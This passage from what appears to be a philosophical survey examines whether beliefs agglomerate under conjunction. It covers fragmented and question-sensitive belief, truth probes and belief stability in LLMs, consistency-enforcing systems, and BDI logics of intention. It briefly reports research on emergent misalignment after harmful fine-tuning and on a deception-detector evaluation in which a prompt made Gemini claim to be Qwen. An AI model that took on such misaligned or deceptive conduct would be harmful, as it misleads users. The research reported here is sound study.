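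This differs from local reasoning by specifying when the agent uses each fragment. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain why that matters with the case of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot answer. If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

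Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information that the agent can use immediately in that situation. For the backup assistant, it might look like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| a customer asks whether the backup runs every night | p |
| a customer asks whether the backup covers email | q |
| a customer asks whether it does both | neither p nor q |

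In its simplest form, the clause for belief refers to a situation c:

- Bφ is true relative to c if φ is true at every world compatible with the information available to the agent in c.

Agglomeration and distribution hold within each situation, but the assistant has p in one situation, q in another, and both in none. We need a further rule to say what it believes overall. If belief in some situation is enough, we return to local reasoning. If the rule requires belief in every situation, agglomeration holds for overall belief, but the assistant believes neither p nor q. Elga and Rayo reject any rule that checks situations one by one, and treat belief as a feature of the whole table of situations.

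### Beliefs that answer questions

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek developed Stalnaker's suggestion in another way, by making belief relative to questions. A question sorts the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. "Does the backup run every night?" has the answers {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, and "Does it cover email?" has {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. A question settles a sentence if each of its answers makes the sentence true at all the worlds in that answer or false at all of them. A simple clause for question-sensitive belief is then:

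- Bφ is true relative to a question if the question settles φ and φ is true on every answer that the agent leaves open.

If the agent answers yes to both questions, it believes p relative to one and q relative to the other, but neither question settles p∧q. For example, {w1, w2} contains w1, where p∧q is true, and w2, where it is false. The agent believes p∧q only if it also considers a question that settles it, such as the combined question with four answers, and leaves only w1 open.

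If a question settles both p and q, it also settles p∧q, so the agent joins beliefs that answer the same question. Agents in Goodman and Salow's theory do this too, but Goodman and Salow use probabilities to decide which answers stay open. Distribution also holds for sentences that the same question settles. It can fail if the agent considers only "Does the backup do both?", with the two answers {w1} and {w2, w3, w4}, because this question does not settle p. A theory can avoid this failure by treating the customer's question as the one with four answers.

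Making belief relative to a question also limits how many beliefs an agent must have. Under local reasoning, an agent that believes p also believes "p or the Moon is made of cheese". Under the question-sensitive clause, it does not believe this relative to "Does the backup run every night?", because answering that question does not settle what the Moon is made of.

### Fitting any answers, or reasoning too well

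Some of these models are so flexible that no behaviour could count against them. For any list of sentences, an awareness model can describe an agent that explicitly believes exactly those sentences. We make no world accessible, so that the agent implicitly believes everything, and let it be aware of only the sentences on the list. An impossible-worlds model can do the same with one accessible world where only those sentences are true. An exercise set by Fagin and colleagues shows that, in general, both kinds of model can describe exactly the same situations as a model that simply stores a list of believed sentences.

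Fagin and colleagues reply that the most expressive model isn't always the most useful, and that the choice depends on the application. An awareness model becomes informative once we say what awareness is and restrict the awareness sets to match. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, go further by computing awareness from the agent's belief base, the beliefs it starts with, so that nobody can adjust the two separately. This is a good answer for a program whose stored sentences we can inspect, but for other agents we would first have to find out what the belief base contains.

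The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to impossible worlds for a different reason. He describes a chess move he made without seeing that it led to an easy checkmate, and asks in which impossible situation the move was safe. Perhaps his opponent couldn't move a bishop, or the bishop was no threat, but no answer seems to describe what he had in mind. He argues that he was failing to use information he had, so he finds fragmentation more promising.

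Fragmented models still require an agent to believe every logical consequence of each single belief, even consequences that are hard to see. An agent under local reasoning may not solve a sudoku if it keeps the rules in one cluster and the printed digits in another. But if it believes the rules and digits as one long conjunction, axiom M requires it to believe the solution as well.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) shows why it is hard to require some logical ability of an agent without requiring perfection. Suppose an agent's probabilities respect every obvious entailment, so that it never considers a sentence more probable than one that obviously follows from it. In a long proof, each line might obviously follow from the one before. The probabilities then never fall from one line to the next, so the last line is at least as probable as the first, even if nobody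 could see the connection without the proof. So an agent with one set of probabilities can't respect all the obvious entailments without also respecting some that are far from obvious.

Their solution gives each row of the access table its own probabilities. These may leave open worlds where words such as "and" lack their standard meaning, so the agent can be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true even if logic settles it. But in each situation, the agent must be certain that these words work normally for the sentences it is attending to. This makes its probabilities locally coherent. For two such sentences p and q, the probability of p∧q must stay within the usual upper and lower limits.

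Elga and Rayo illustrate this with Dr Watson, whom an associate of Professor Moriarty offers a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S∧¬W)∨S) ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ ((S∧W)∨W))

The sentence Watson is considering is a contradiction, because its parts require that S is true, that W is true, and that they are not both true. Watson does not see this at first, and a snap decision could cost him £5. Rather than decide at once, he considers S∧¬W, then (S∧¬W)∨S, and so on. Each step adds a little logical information to every row of his table, until the sentence has probability zero in every row and he declines the offer. Elga and Rayo also treat whether to keep thinking as a choice, and assess it by its expected benefit.

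Local coherence is still demanding. Elga and Rayo give an example, which they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, of a poker player who attends only to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". He assigns probability 4/52 to the first, 13/52 to the second, and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Local coherence requires him to assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart" immediately, although a reasonable player might need a moment. Elga and Rayo accept this objection and call their version a toy model. They expect that no neat formula will capture what is obvious to ordinary people.

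Finer rows would make the agent less ideal, but a table with a separate row for every question would only record the answers. Elga and Rayo say the rows should be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough that the table remains a systematic description. Because they do not require each row to match a part of the agent's mind, they can use the same kind of table for very different agents, but the table does not show why an agent fails to conjoin its beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats fragmentation as one account of why agents lack access to information, and distinguishes it from an account based on how they process their representations.

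A table with fairly coarse rows makes predictions. Suppose a customer asks the backup assistant, in a single message, how likely it is that the backup runs every night, that it covers email, and that it does both. If we treat the message as one situation and the assistant gives 0.95 to each of the first two claims, local coherence requires at least 0.90 for the conjunction. A much lower figure would show that the assistant lacks this logical competence or that the row is too coarse. The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected from GPT-OSS-120B fit the prediction, since they were nearly coherent when one query contained all the questions. We could always explain a failure by treating each question in the message as a separate situation, but then the table would predict nothing about the conjunction.

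## Whether a language model has one set of beliefs

A Kripke model of a believer assumes one agent, with one set of accessible worlds that fixes everything it believes at a given moment. It also assumes that the agent believes propositions, regardless of their wording. These assumptions suit the cold-store machine, because its designer chose what counts as the agent and what each register means. Nobody makes these choices for a language model. One network serves every customer, but it processes different text in each conversation, and a prompt can make it write as a different character.

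If any of the assumptions fails, agglomeration can fail too. When the backup assistant says yes to p in one conversation and yes to q in another, the answers might come from two agents, or from one agent that relies on different accessible worlds at different times, as in the fragmented models. Alternatively, the assistant might have attitudes to sentences and fail to recognise the first two customers' claims in the third customer's wording.

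Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some philosophers take propositions to be structures built from concepts, and others sets of possible worlds. If propositions have structure, "p and q" and "q and p" could be different, and an agent could believe only one of them. In a Kripke model, an agent that believes one also believes the other. Chalmers also distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from active judgments, which would be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. All conversations with a model share its weights, but each has its own activations, so the model might have one set of lasting beliefs and many sets of judgments.

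### Four criteria for belief

Whether a language model has one set of beliefs depends on what would count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the network. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for good forecasts. A language model cannot receive money, but researchers can inspect and change every number inside it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true using only the activations the sentence produces in the model.

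Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the readings are mostly right about facts the model should know | the probe reads "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | readings of related sentences fit together, and the probe also works on negations, conjunctions and rewordings | reversing the order of a conjunction changes the reading |
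| Uniformity | the same way of reading works across subjects | the probe works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | the model draws on what the probe reads when it produces text | altering those activations has no effect on the answers |

A representation can meet each of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to varying degrees. The coherence criterion makes some of the standard logic part of the definition of belief. If a network represented p and q as true but almost never represented p∧q as true, Herrmann and Levinstein would have a reason to doubt that it had beliefs. They require only approximate coherence, so a system can have beliefs even if it occasionally fails to believe the conjunction of two claims it believes.

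No criterion is enough by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negations. Coherence is also too weak, because truth at some arbitrary possible world is a perfectly coherent property. Herrmann and Levinstein give "believed by most Westerners" as another property that a coherence test might pick out. That property need not agglomerate, since, as in the majority model, most people can believe p and most can believe q while few believe both.

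Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to probes on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations in a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour, as the use criterion requires. Training on varied data gave a direction that worked across subjects. Coherence, the criterion that covers conjunction, was only moderate.

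### Truth probes on conjunctions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes trained only on simple statements also work on compound ones. The statements covered six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They measured the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

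All four kinds of probe scored above 0.5 on both conjunctions and disjunctions, though on three topics they did noticeably worse on disjunctions. The probes detected something the network had learned, since their scores on simple statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58 when Bao and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones.

Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated statements for all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failures to weak models, which lack a consistent representation of truth, rather than to the probes.

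The results for "and" and "or" are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a probe ignored the connecting word and gave each compound sentence the average truth value of its parts:

| Parts | Average | "p and q" | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 1 | true | true |
| one true | 0.5 | false | true |
| neither true | 0 | false | false |

The probe would score every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one. It would get a perfect result on each set even though it treated "and" and "or" alike. A better test would compare the probe's scores for the conjunction and the disjunction of two statements, exactly one of which is true.

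The measure also has no threshold for belief. A probe could rank all the conjunctions perfectly while scoring even the true ones too low to count as believed. The model would then believe p and believe q without believing p∧q, and the test would not detect this.

Herrmann and Levinstein mention a result that bears more directly on how a network handles "and". A network processes text in a sequence of layers, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers. We would expect this if the network first assessed the parts of a sentence and then combined them. The cold-store machine had nothing to do the combining until its owner added a circuit.

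### Truth or plausibility

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be measuring how plausible or likely a statement sounds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, acknowledge this possibility for their own probes, and one of their results gives it some support. They collected false claims that a historical figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

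Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the score of these historical errors by only 0.05, to 0.43. They must have scored about 0.38 before the training, when the model was not playing a character. If the model has learned that there is no aether, a probe that measured only truth should have scored the claim that it exists near 0. The model may be unsure about some of these claims, but the probe may also give higher scores to claims that sound scientific.

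The probe scores are somewhat related to the model's behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert a claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation for single statements was weak, at 0.21.

The difference between truth and plausibility matters for conjunctions because an added detail can make a story more plausible while making it less probable, as in the Linda problem. A probe that tracks plausibility could therefore score p∧q higher than p. We would then conclude that the model violated distribution, when the error was in the probe.

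### Graded stability

A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo then fits less well with the rest of what it accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad, turns this idea into a measurement based on Leitgeb's theory. It works in five steps:

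1. A probe gives each statement three probabilities, for "true", "false" and "neither". Statements about invented places and things supply the training examples for "neither".
2. The model counts as believing a statement if "true" is the most probable of the three, and as suspending judgment if "neither" is.
3. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes.
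4. For each belief P, and each other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, a probe reads the sentence "Given x, P" and gives the probability that it is true.
5. The stability of P is the share of these statements x for which that probability is above t.

A belief that is stable in Leitgeb's all-or-nothing sense would score 1. Dies and colleagues applied the measure to twelve open-weight models released between February 2024 and March 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical average scores were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across different models, which could reflect the statements themselves or the shared measurement method.

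The fourth step measures something closer to a conjunction than a conditional probability. In the three-valued logic behind the measure, "Given x, P" is true when P is true and x is not false, and it is neither true nor false when x is false. Suppose P is 90% likely to be true, and an unrelated statement x is 60% likely to be true and 40% likely to be false. The ordinary conditional probability of P given x is 0.9, but the probability that "Given x, P" is true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With a threshold of 0.6, x would count against P even though it has no bearing on it.

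Dies and colleagues chose this version so that "neither" would count against a belief. They also tried a version that divides by the chance that the sentence is either true or false, which restores 0.9 in the example. Most of its stability scores were close to 1, though it ranked beliefs in a broadly similar way. Some of the instability in the main results may therefore come from doubt about x rather than from x undermining P. Like an agent with a Lockean threshold, the model can be confident of each claim but less confident that both are true.

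The readings for P, for x and for "Given x, P" were exactly coherent in at most 0.21% of pairs for any model and subject, but they were usually close. Making them coherent typically required adjusting each probability by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. Even adjustments this small could change a stability score if many readings lie near the threshold.

To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true and then challenged its answer three times. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026 on a probability scale, and the uncertainty interval included zero in 24 of the 36 cases. Movement in either direction counted,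 so a belief that grew stronger under challenge could also look unstable. At best, then, knowing a belief's stability as well as its probability makes it slightly easier to predict how much the belief will move when challenged.

### One number for sixteen answers

Another approach is to test whether beliefs help predict what a model will do, without looking at its activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a particular player was the werewolf, and the model answered 16 separate prompts about it.

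In three prompts, a model had to say how likely the answer was to be yes, and in thirteen it had to make a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, offered a bet that gains two points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no, or told that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as a false accusation. An agent that maximises its expected score would use the same probability threshold in all three cases.

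Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a decision j, they assumed that

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = aⱼ + bⱼ × ln(z / (1 − z))

with bⱼ above zero, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ belong to the decision and stay the same for every case. If the model's answers do not come from a common belief, no choice of z will fit them.

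For the most capable models, z inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests covered nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the fit was much worse for the weaker ones. Weaker models also changed their decisions depending on the form of the problem, such as by requiring a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of z.

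Giving each case two hidden numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that a capable model has one opinion about one question, across quite different wordings and tasks. It doesn't show whether the model's opinions about different questions combine. With a single yes-or-no unknown, there are only two worlds, and one number fixes the probabilities of both. A test for p, q and p∧q would need the four worlds of the backup example. We could infer three numbers for each case, which fix the probabilities of all four worlds, and see whether they predict the model's answers about p, q and p∧q.

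### The network, the conversation or the persona

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether the believer is the network or an instance of it, meaning the network together with the text it is reading. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a single case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one instance helped to predict those of another, but answers from the same instance were generally better predictors.

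This variation can make agglomeration fail for the model as a whole even if it holds within every instance. Suppose the backup assistant's reasoning can go three ways, all equally likely, so that it affirms both p and q, only p, or only q. In each case, its answer about p∧q is consistent with its answers about p and q. If we ask each question many times and take the most common answer, we get yes to p, yes to q and no to p∧q. This is the majority model, with instances in place of advisers. Asking more often would not remove the conflict, because it comes from differences in the reasoning rather than from occasional mistakes.

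We therefore have to say how the beliefs of instances add up to the beliefs of the network. If each instance joins its own beliefs, the possibilities are:

| Believer | What it believes | Do its beliefs join? |
|---|---|---|
| one instance | whatever that instance accepts | yes |
| the network, strictly | whatever every instance accepts | yes |
| the network, by majority | whatever most instances accept | not always |
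| the network, loosely | whatever at least one instance accepts | not always |

The strict reading keeps the standard logic but may leave the network with few beliefs, because context can change many of its answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced the model's accuracy on these questions to 33.8%. In one example, the model named the right vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until other speakers in the conversation agreed on someone else.

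Xu and colleagues found that a model's answers about a fact were more robust when it also knew related facts. They scored each fact by how often the model got it and the related facts right, and compared the top and bottom 35%. In a test where other speakers put pressure on the model, accuracy fell by 17.6% in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom group, although the model had answered every question in both groups correctly beforehand.

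A person can change her mind and still have one set of beliefs at a time. If she hears several colleagues agree on a name, she may reasonably doubt her own memory. The results are evidence against the view that the network carries a fixed set of beliefs into every conversation, but they are consistent with a Kripke model of a single instance at a single moment.

An instance becomes harder to track as the conversation grows. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so a model could lose marks only for failing to stick to its choices, not for lack of knowledge. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

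A third candidate for the believer is the persona, the character that a model plays. Sturgeon and colleagues induced fifteen historical personas, ten of them real people. With a suitable prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character, but its truth probe readings hardly changed. Training had effects that depended on the method:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score of false claims | False claims defended when challenged |
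|---|---|---|
| in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| a longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| harmful advice on a narrow subject | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row uses different false claims, and its probe figure covers only those that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Training on narrow harmful material sometimes makes a model's behaviour worse in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Such training moved the probe readings most. The longer character training made the model about as stubborn but moved the readings less than half as far. The probes make it much less clear that the character-trained model acquired new beliefs, though behaviour alone would suggest that both models did.

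Prompts can also do more than make a model play a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt set up an obviously fictional scene, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. "Pretend you are Qwen" also lacked the lasting effect of "You are Qwen." Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible prompt may change what the model believes, in which case a false statement about its identity would be honest.

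Explicit role-play does not seem to create a separate believer, but plausible information in a prompt can change what an instance believes, and some training can change the network. The best candidate for an agent with one set of accessible worlds is an instance at a given point in a conversation. The stock forecasts fit this view because they were more coherent within a single query. The backup assistant's three conversations would then involve three believers that share most of their knowledge, and would not show that any of them had failed to join two of its own beliefs.

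### Systems that make answers consistent

Customers will not care which instance gave which answer, and a company can try to make the answers agree. Researchers have been building systems to do this for several years. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced BeliefBank, which stores a language model's yes-or-no answers together with rules such as "if something is a bird, it has wings". A solver looks for the set of answers that best fits both the rules and the model's confidence in its original answers. When the system asks the model a new question, it can also include relevant stored answers in the prompt.

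ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, needs no handwritten rules. The language model proposes several answers to each question, and a second model estimates whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other. A solver then picks the best combination. Neither system changes the language model's weights.

Suppose the backup assistant answers "yes" to p with confidence 0.9, "yes" to q with confidence 0.8, and "no" to p∧q with confidence 0.6. If a solver of this kind restores consistency by changing the answers with the lowest total confidence, it would change the "no" to a "yes". If the assistant's confidence in the "no" had been 0.95, the solver would change the answer about q instead. As with Levi's commitments, the system can either accept the conjunction or give up one of its parts.

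This repair requires a rule that connects three sentences, but the rules in BeliefBank and the comparisons in ConCoRD connect only two at a time. Two-sentence rules can enforce distribution, because p∧q implies both p and q, but they cannot enforce agglomeration. The assistant's three answers break no two-sentence rule, so the solver would not change them. A solver can easily add the missing rule, provided someone recognises that the third question is the conjunction of the other two.

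At ICLR 2025, Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari presented a method that trains the network itself to respect logical rules. The method treats the model's probabilities for a group of sentences as independent, calculates the chance that truth values drawn from them would satisfy the rules, and penalises the model when this chance is low. They reported better consistency, including on similar facts outside the training set.

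To apply this kind of penalty to conjunction, let r be the sentence "the backup runs every night and covers email", with the rule that r is true exactly when p and q both are. If the model gives 0.9 to p and to q, independent draws make both true with probability 0.81. The rule is satisfied if r is then true, or if p and q are not both true and r is false:

| Probability of r | Chance that the rule is satisfied | Penalty (−ln of the chance) |
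|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.376 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 | 0.717 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 0.810 | 0.21 |

The penalty rightly discourages the first answer, which is far below the lower limit of 0.8 for a conjunction of these claims. But the penalty is smallest when the model is certain of r, although no coherent agent can give r a probability above 0.9. If the model gives both p and q nonzero probability, the penalty is zero only when the model is certain that all three sentences are true. Training a model to give consistent yes-or-no answers can therefore make its probabilities less coherent during training, and it rewards confidence whether or not the model has grounds for that confidence. The Dutch-book penalty avoids this problem because it is zero for any coherent probabilities.

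Xu and colleagues address a different weakness by training a model to keep its answer to a question the same across contexts. Their method made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle than other training methods did. This would help separate instances agree about p and about q, but it does not teach them to combine the two.

### Which system has joined beliefs

When a network is combined with a store of answers and a solver, a Kripke model can be true of the whole service but false of the network inside it. If the final answers satisfy all the rules, we can take the accessible worlds to be those where every stored answer is true. The service then believes whatever is true at all of these worlds, so if it believes two claims, it also believes their conjunction. The network would still give its old answers if someone questioned it directly. The description can also fail for the service,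 because the solver may break a rule when the network's confidence outweighs it, and sentences that no rule mentions can still conflict with what the service has said.

Logic-constrained training changes the network itself and uses no separate store, so any improvement appears in every instance. But training reduces violations of the logical constraints without eliminating them, and it covers only certain kinds of sentences. A Kripke model is therefore an approximation of the network's beliefs, which may be good for facts about animals and poor for a customer's backup settings.

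For the backup company, it is also natural to assign commitments to the service. The service can keep a record of what it told each customer, which no instance can do alone, so it can correct the third answer or withdraw one of the first two. But a strict joining rule then commits the service to the conjunction of everything in its store, however unlikely that conjunction is to be true. The long book's author faced the same problem in her preface.

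## Conjoined intentions, goals and obligations

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, describe Bobby, a household robot that is supposed to buy groceries in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon. Bobby has enough money for either purchase but not for both. Anyone who believes that Bobby will make each purchase is mistaken about at least one of them. But someone who merely wants Bobby to make each purchase has made no mistake, even if she knows about the budget. Whether agglomeration holds for what an agent pursues therefore depends on the attitude:

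| Attitude | Does it agglomerate? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | no | someone wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, but has time for only one |
| Aim (what an agent is trying to achieve) | no | a player tries for each of two prizes that nobody can win together |
| Intention | yes, on most accounts | someone who intends to ski at Zermatt and intends to ski at Chamonix intends to ski at both |
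| Obligation | disputed | someone has promised to be in two places at once |

Desires may not obey distribution either. Nicholas would love a free trip on a private jet but doesn't want a trip on a private jet, because he would probably have to pay for it. But he could not intend to take a free trip on a private jet without intending to take a trip on one.

### Two linked video games

The basketball example comes from *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), which explains why intentions are held to a stricter standard than desires. People form intentions in advance to coordinate their activities over time and with each other. Someone who intends to be at home all morning can arrange for a delivery then. For her intentions to help her coordinate, they have to fit into one plan that she could carry out in full if her beliefs are true. Bratman calls such intentions strongly consistent.

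In Bratman's best-known example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he guides a missile towards a target, and there is a reward for hitting either target. He knows the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he can hit either one but not both. Playing both games can still be sensible. Suppose each missile independently has a 30% chance of being on course, and both arrive at the same moment. He wins if exactly one is on course, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.30 if he plays one game. Playing both improves his chances as long as his chance at each target is below one half.

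The player in Bratman's example is trying to hit each of two targets but isn't trying to hit both, so aims do not agglomerate. Bratman argues that he does not intend to hit either target. The targets are alike, so if he intended to hit one, he would also intend to hit the other. He would then be irrational, because those intentions could not fit into a plan he believed possible, but he is not irrational. He may intend only to try for each target. Bratman thinks that if the player hits target 1, he hits it intentionally, so people can do something intentionally without intending to do it.

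Some philosophers reply that trying to do something already involves intending to do it. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers them a weaker requirement. An agent that intends one end should not also intend another if it believes that intending the second would prevent the first. The player meets this requirement because he is not a good enough shot to believe that intending to hit target 1 will make him hit it. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it, intending to hit both would violate the requirement.

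Núñez does not argue that the weaker requirement is correct. Anyone who uses it to allow that the player intends each hit must give up agglomeration for intentions, since otherwise the player would intend something he knows is impossible.

### Belief-desire-intention logics

Computer scientists drew on Bratman's work when they developed belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics to specify how artificial agents should behave. In the logic of Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, each world is a complete course of events. One accessibility relation leads to the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. Another leads to the worlds the agent has chosen, where everything it has settled on comes about. With G for "the agent has the goal that", the clause is the familiar one:

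- Gφ is true at w if φ is true at every world the agent has chosen at w.

The agent must choose at least one world, and every chosen world must be compatible with its beliefs. G is therefore a normal operator that satisfies axiom D, so goals agglomerate, distribute and never conflict. The video-game player cannot have each hit as a goal in this sense, because no world compatible with his beliefs contains both hits. Goals in this logic include only what the agent has settled on, not everything it is trying to achieve.

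Nothing in this clause stops an agent from changing its goals at every moment. An early version of Bobby has this fault. It sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone asks it to clean the house, puts down the mop when someone else wants the snow off a car, and finishes nothing. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if:

- at every chosen world, p is true at some later time;
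- the agent believes that p is not true now;
- the agent will keep the goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p never will be.

Another version also lets the agent drop a goal when its reason for the goal no longer applies. An intention is then, roughly, a persistent goal to have done something while believing that one was about to do it.

Persistent goals do not follow the rules for conjunction that G follows. Suppose Bobby has a persistent goal of being at the shop and another of being at home with the mop. If he is later in each place at every chosen world, but never in both at once, he does not have the persistent goal of being in both at once. Distribution also fails. A robot that has bread and is going out for milk can have "there is bread and milk in the house" as a persistent goal, but not "there is bread in the house", because it believes this is already true. Singh's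 practical commitments raise the same two problems.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) gave intentions their own accessibility relation. In their logic, belief obeys KD45, while goals and intentions each obey KD. An agent therefore believes a conjunction exactly when it believes each conjunct, and the same holds for goals and intentions. How long an intention lasts depends on the agent's commitment strategy. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops the intention if it no longer has the goal.

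### The patient who expects pain

Cohen and Levesque also gave the standard example of a side effect. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and expects this to hurt, but he does not intend to be in pain. Five worlds are enough to show the difficulty:

| World | He goes to the dentist | The tooth is filled | It hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | yes | yes | yes |
| d2 | yes | yes | no |
| d3 | yes | no | no |
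| d4 | no | no | no |
| d5 | no | yes | yes |

The patient believes that he can't get a filling without going to the dentist and that a filling will hurt, so only d1, d3 and d4 are compatible with his beliefs. Let f be "the tooth is filled" and h be "it hurts". If the worlds that determine his intentions must be compatible with his beliefs, and I is a normal operator, he intends the pain:

1. If (the patient's intention)
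2. B(f→h) (his belief)
3. I(f→h) (from 2, because f→h is true at every world compatible with his beliefs)
4. Ih (axiom K, from 1 and 3)

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who wants a filling and expects it to hurt has the pain as one of his goals, but it need not be a persistent goal. If the dentist offers him an anaesthetic, he stops expecting pain and drops it as a goal, although it has not happened and is still possible. He therefore never intended it. This answer depends on his being able to stop believing that fillings hurt. If he were permanently convinced that fillings and pain always go together, he would keep both goals for exactly the same time, and pain would be a persistent goal too.

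Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem by allowing intention worlds that are incompatible with the agent's beliefs. If the patient's intention worlds are d1 and d2, he intends the filling and the visit to the dentist, but not the pain. But the logic also allows his intention worlds to be d1 and d5, and he would then intend the filling and the pain, but not the visit.

In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein pose a dilemma for any theory that applies Hintikka's clause for belief to intention without further changes. If the worlds compatible with an agent's intentions must also be compatible with its beliefs, the agent intends every consequence it foresees. If they need not be, the agent can fail to intend the necessary means to its ends. A further problem in either case is that the agent must intend every logical consequence of what it intends. For example, the police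 may intend to arrest whoever committed a murder. They can do so only if there was a murder, so every normal modal logic implies that they intend there to have been one.

### Intentions as answers to a practical question

Beddor and Goldstein's solution is to keep the intention worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, but to add a decision problem. This is a question about what to do, and it sorts the possible worlds into groups, one for each course of action the agent is considering. A decision problem settles a sentence in the same sense as a question does in the question-sensitive theory of belief. The clause has two parts:

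- Iφ is true at w if φ is true at every intention world at w, and the agent's decision problem at w settles φ.

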